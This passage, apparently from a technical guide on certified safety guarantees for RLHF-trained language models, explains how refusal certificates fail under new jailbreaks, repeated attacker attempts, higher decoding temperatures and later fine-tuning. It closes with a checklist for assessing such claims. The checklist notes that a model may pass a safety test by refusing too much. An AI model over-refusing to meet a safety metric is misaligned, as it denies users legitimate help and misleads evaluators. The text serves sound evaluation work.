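Like the results of any test on held-out prompts, the HC-RLHF guarantee applies only if users send the same kinds of prompts as the test set contains. Suppose a model fails on 5% of harmful requests of the kinds tested. If 10% of the harmful requests from users are a new kind of jailbreak that works 60% of the time, the overall failure rate is 10.5%.

Attackers can also keep trying, so they can succeed even if the model rarely fails. The developer can test known attacks separately, but the result covers only the attacks tested.

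#### Changed decoding

A test result applies only to the settings used to generate the responses. At temperature T, the software divides the logarithms of the next-token probabilities by T and converts them back to probabilities that sum to 1, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose the first token decides whether a response is a refusal, and the model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 at temperature 1. It would refuse 98.5% of the time at temperature 0.7, but only 81% of the time at temperature 2. A guarantee based on tests at 0.7 therefore doesn't cover users who choose a higher temperature. A new system prompt can also change the refusal rate. The developer should test each permitted configuration, or at least those likely to be least safe.

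#### Later fine-tuning

The certificate also stops applying after any later change to the weights, even when the new training data is meant to improve safety. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers with reasoning. The share of harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 41.2% on the StrongReject benchmark but fell from 43.0% to 39.7% on another, WildJailbreak. A developer who repeated only the WildJailbreak test would have concluded that the fine-tuning had made the model slightly safer.

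If a certified model is changed only slightly, the coin-flip bound can extend its certificate to the new version. Suppose a developer has certified a 95% refusal rate, and the later model's divergence from the certified one is at most 0.021 nats on the same distribution of harmful prompts. The later model's refusal rate is then at least 90%. Repeating the refusal test will usually be easier and give a tighter result.

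### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. **Which quantity has a limit?** It may be a refusal rate, a rate of harmful help, an average learned cost, the likelihood of stored responses or a divergence. Only the first two say directly how often the model fails.
2. **Which model does it cover?** Check whether the proof is about an exact optimum, an average over the run or the released weights.
3. **How large is the bound with real numbers?** Put in the actual response length, divergence and error margins. A limit above 100% on a failure rate says nothing.
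4. **Which prompts went into the average?** Look for separate figures on harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look risky, and known attacks.
5. **Who checked the scorer?** There should be human labels on a random sample of the final model's responses, including ones the scorer approved.
6. **How many independent prompts were in the test, and how many models took it?** Count failed attempts and discarded checkpoints.
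7. **Do the settings match actual use?** Compare the temperature, system prompt and any later changes to the weights.
8. **Does the same model also meet a limit on over-refusal?** If nobody measured it, the model may have passed by refusing too much.
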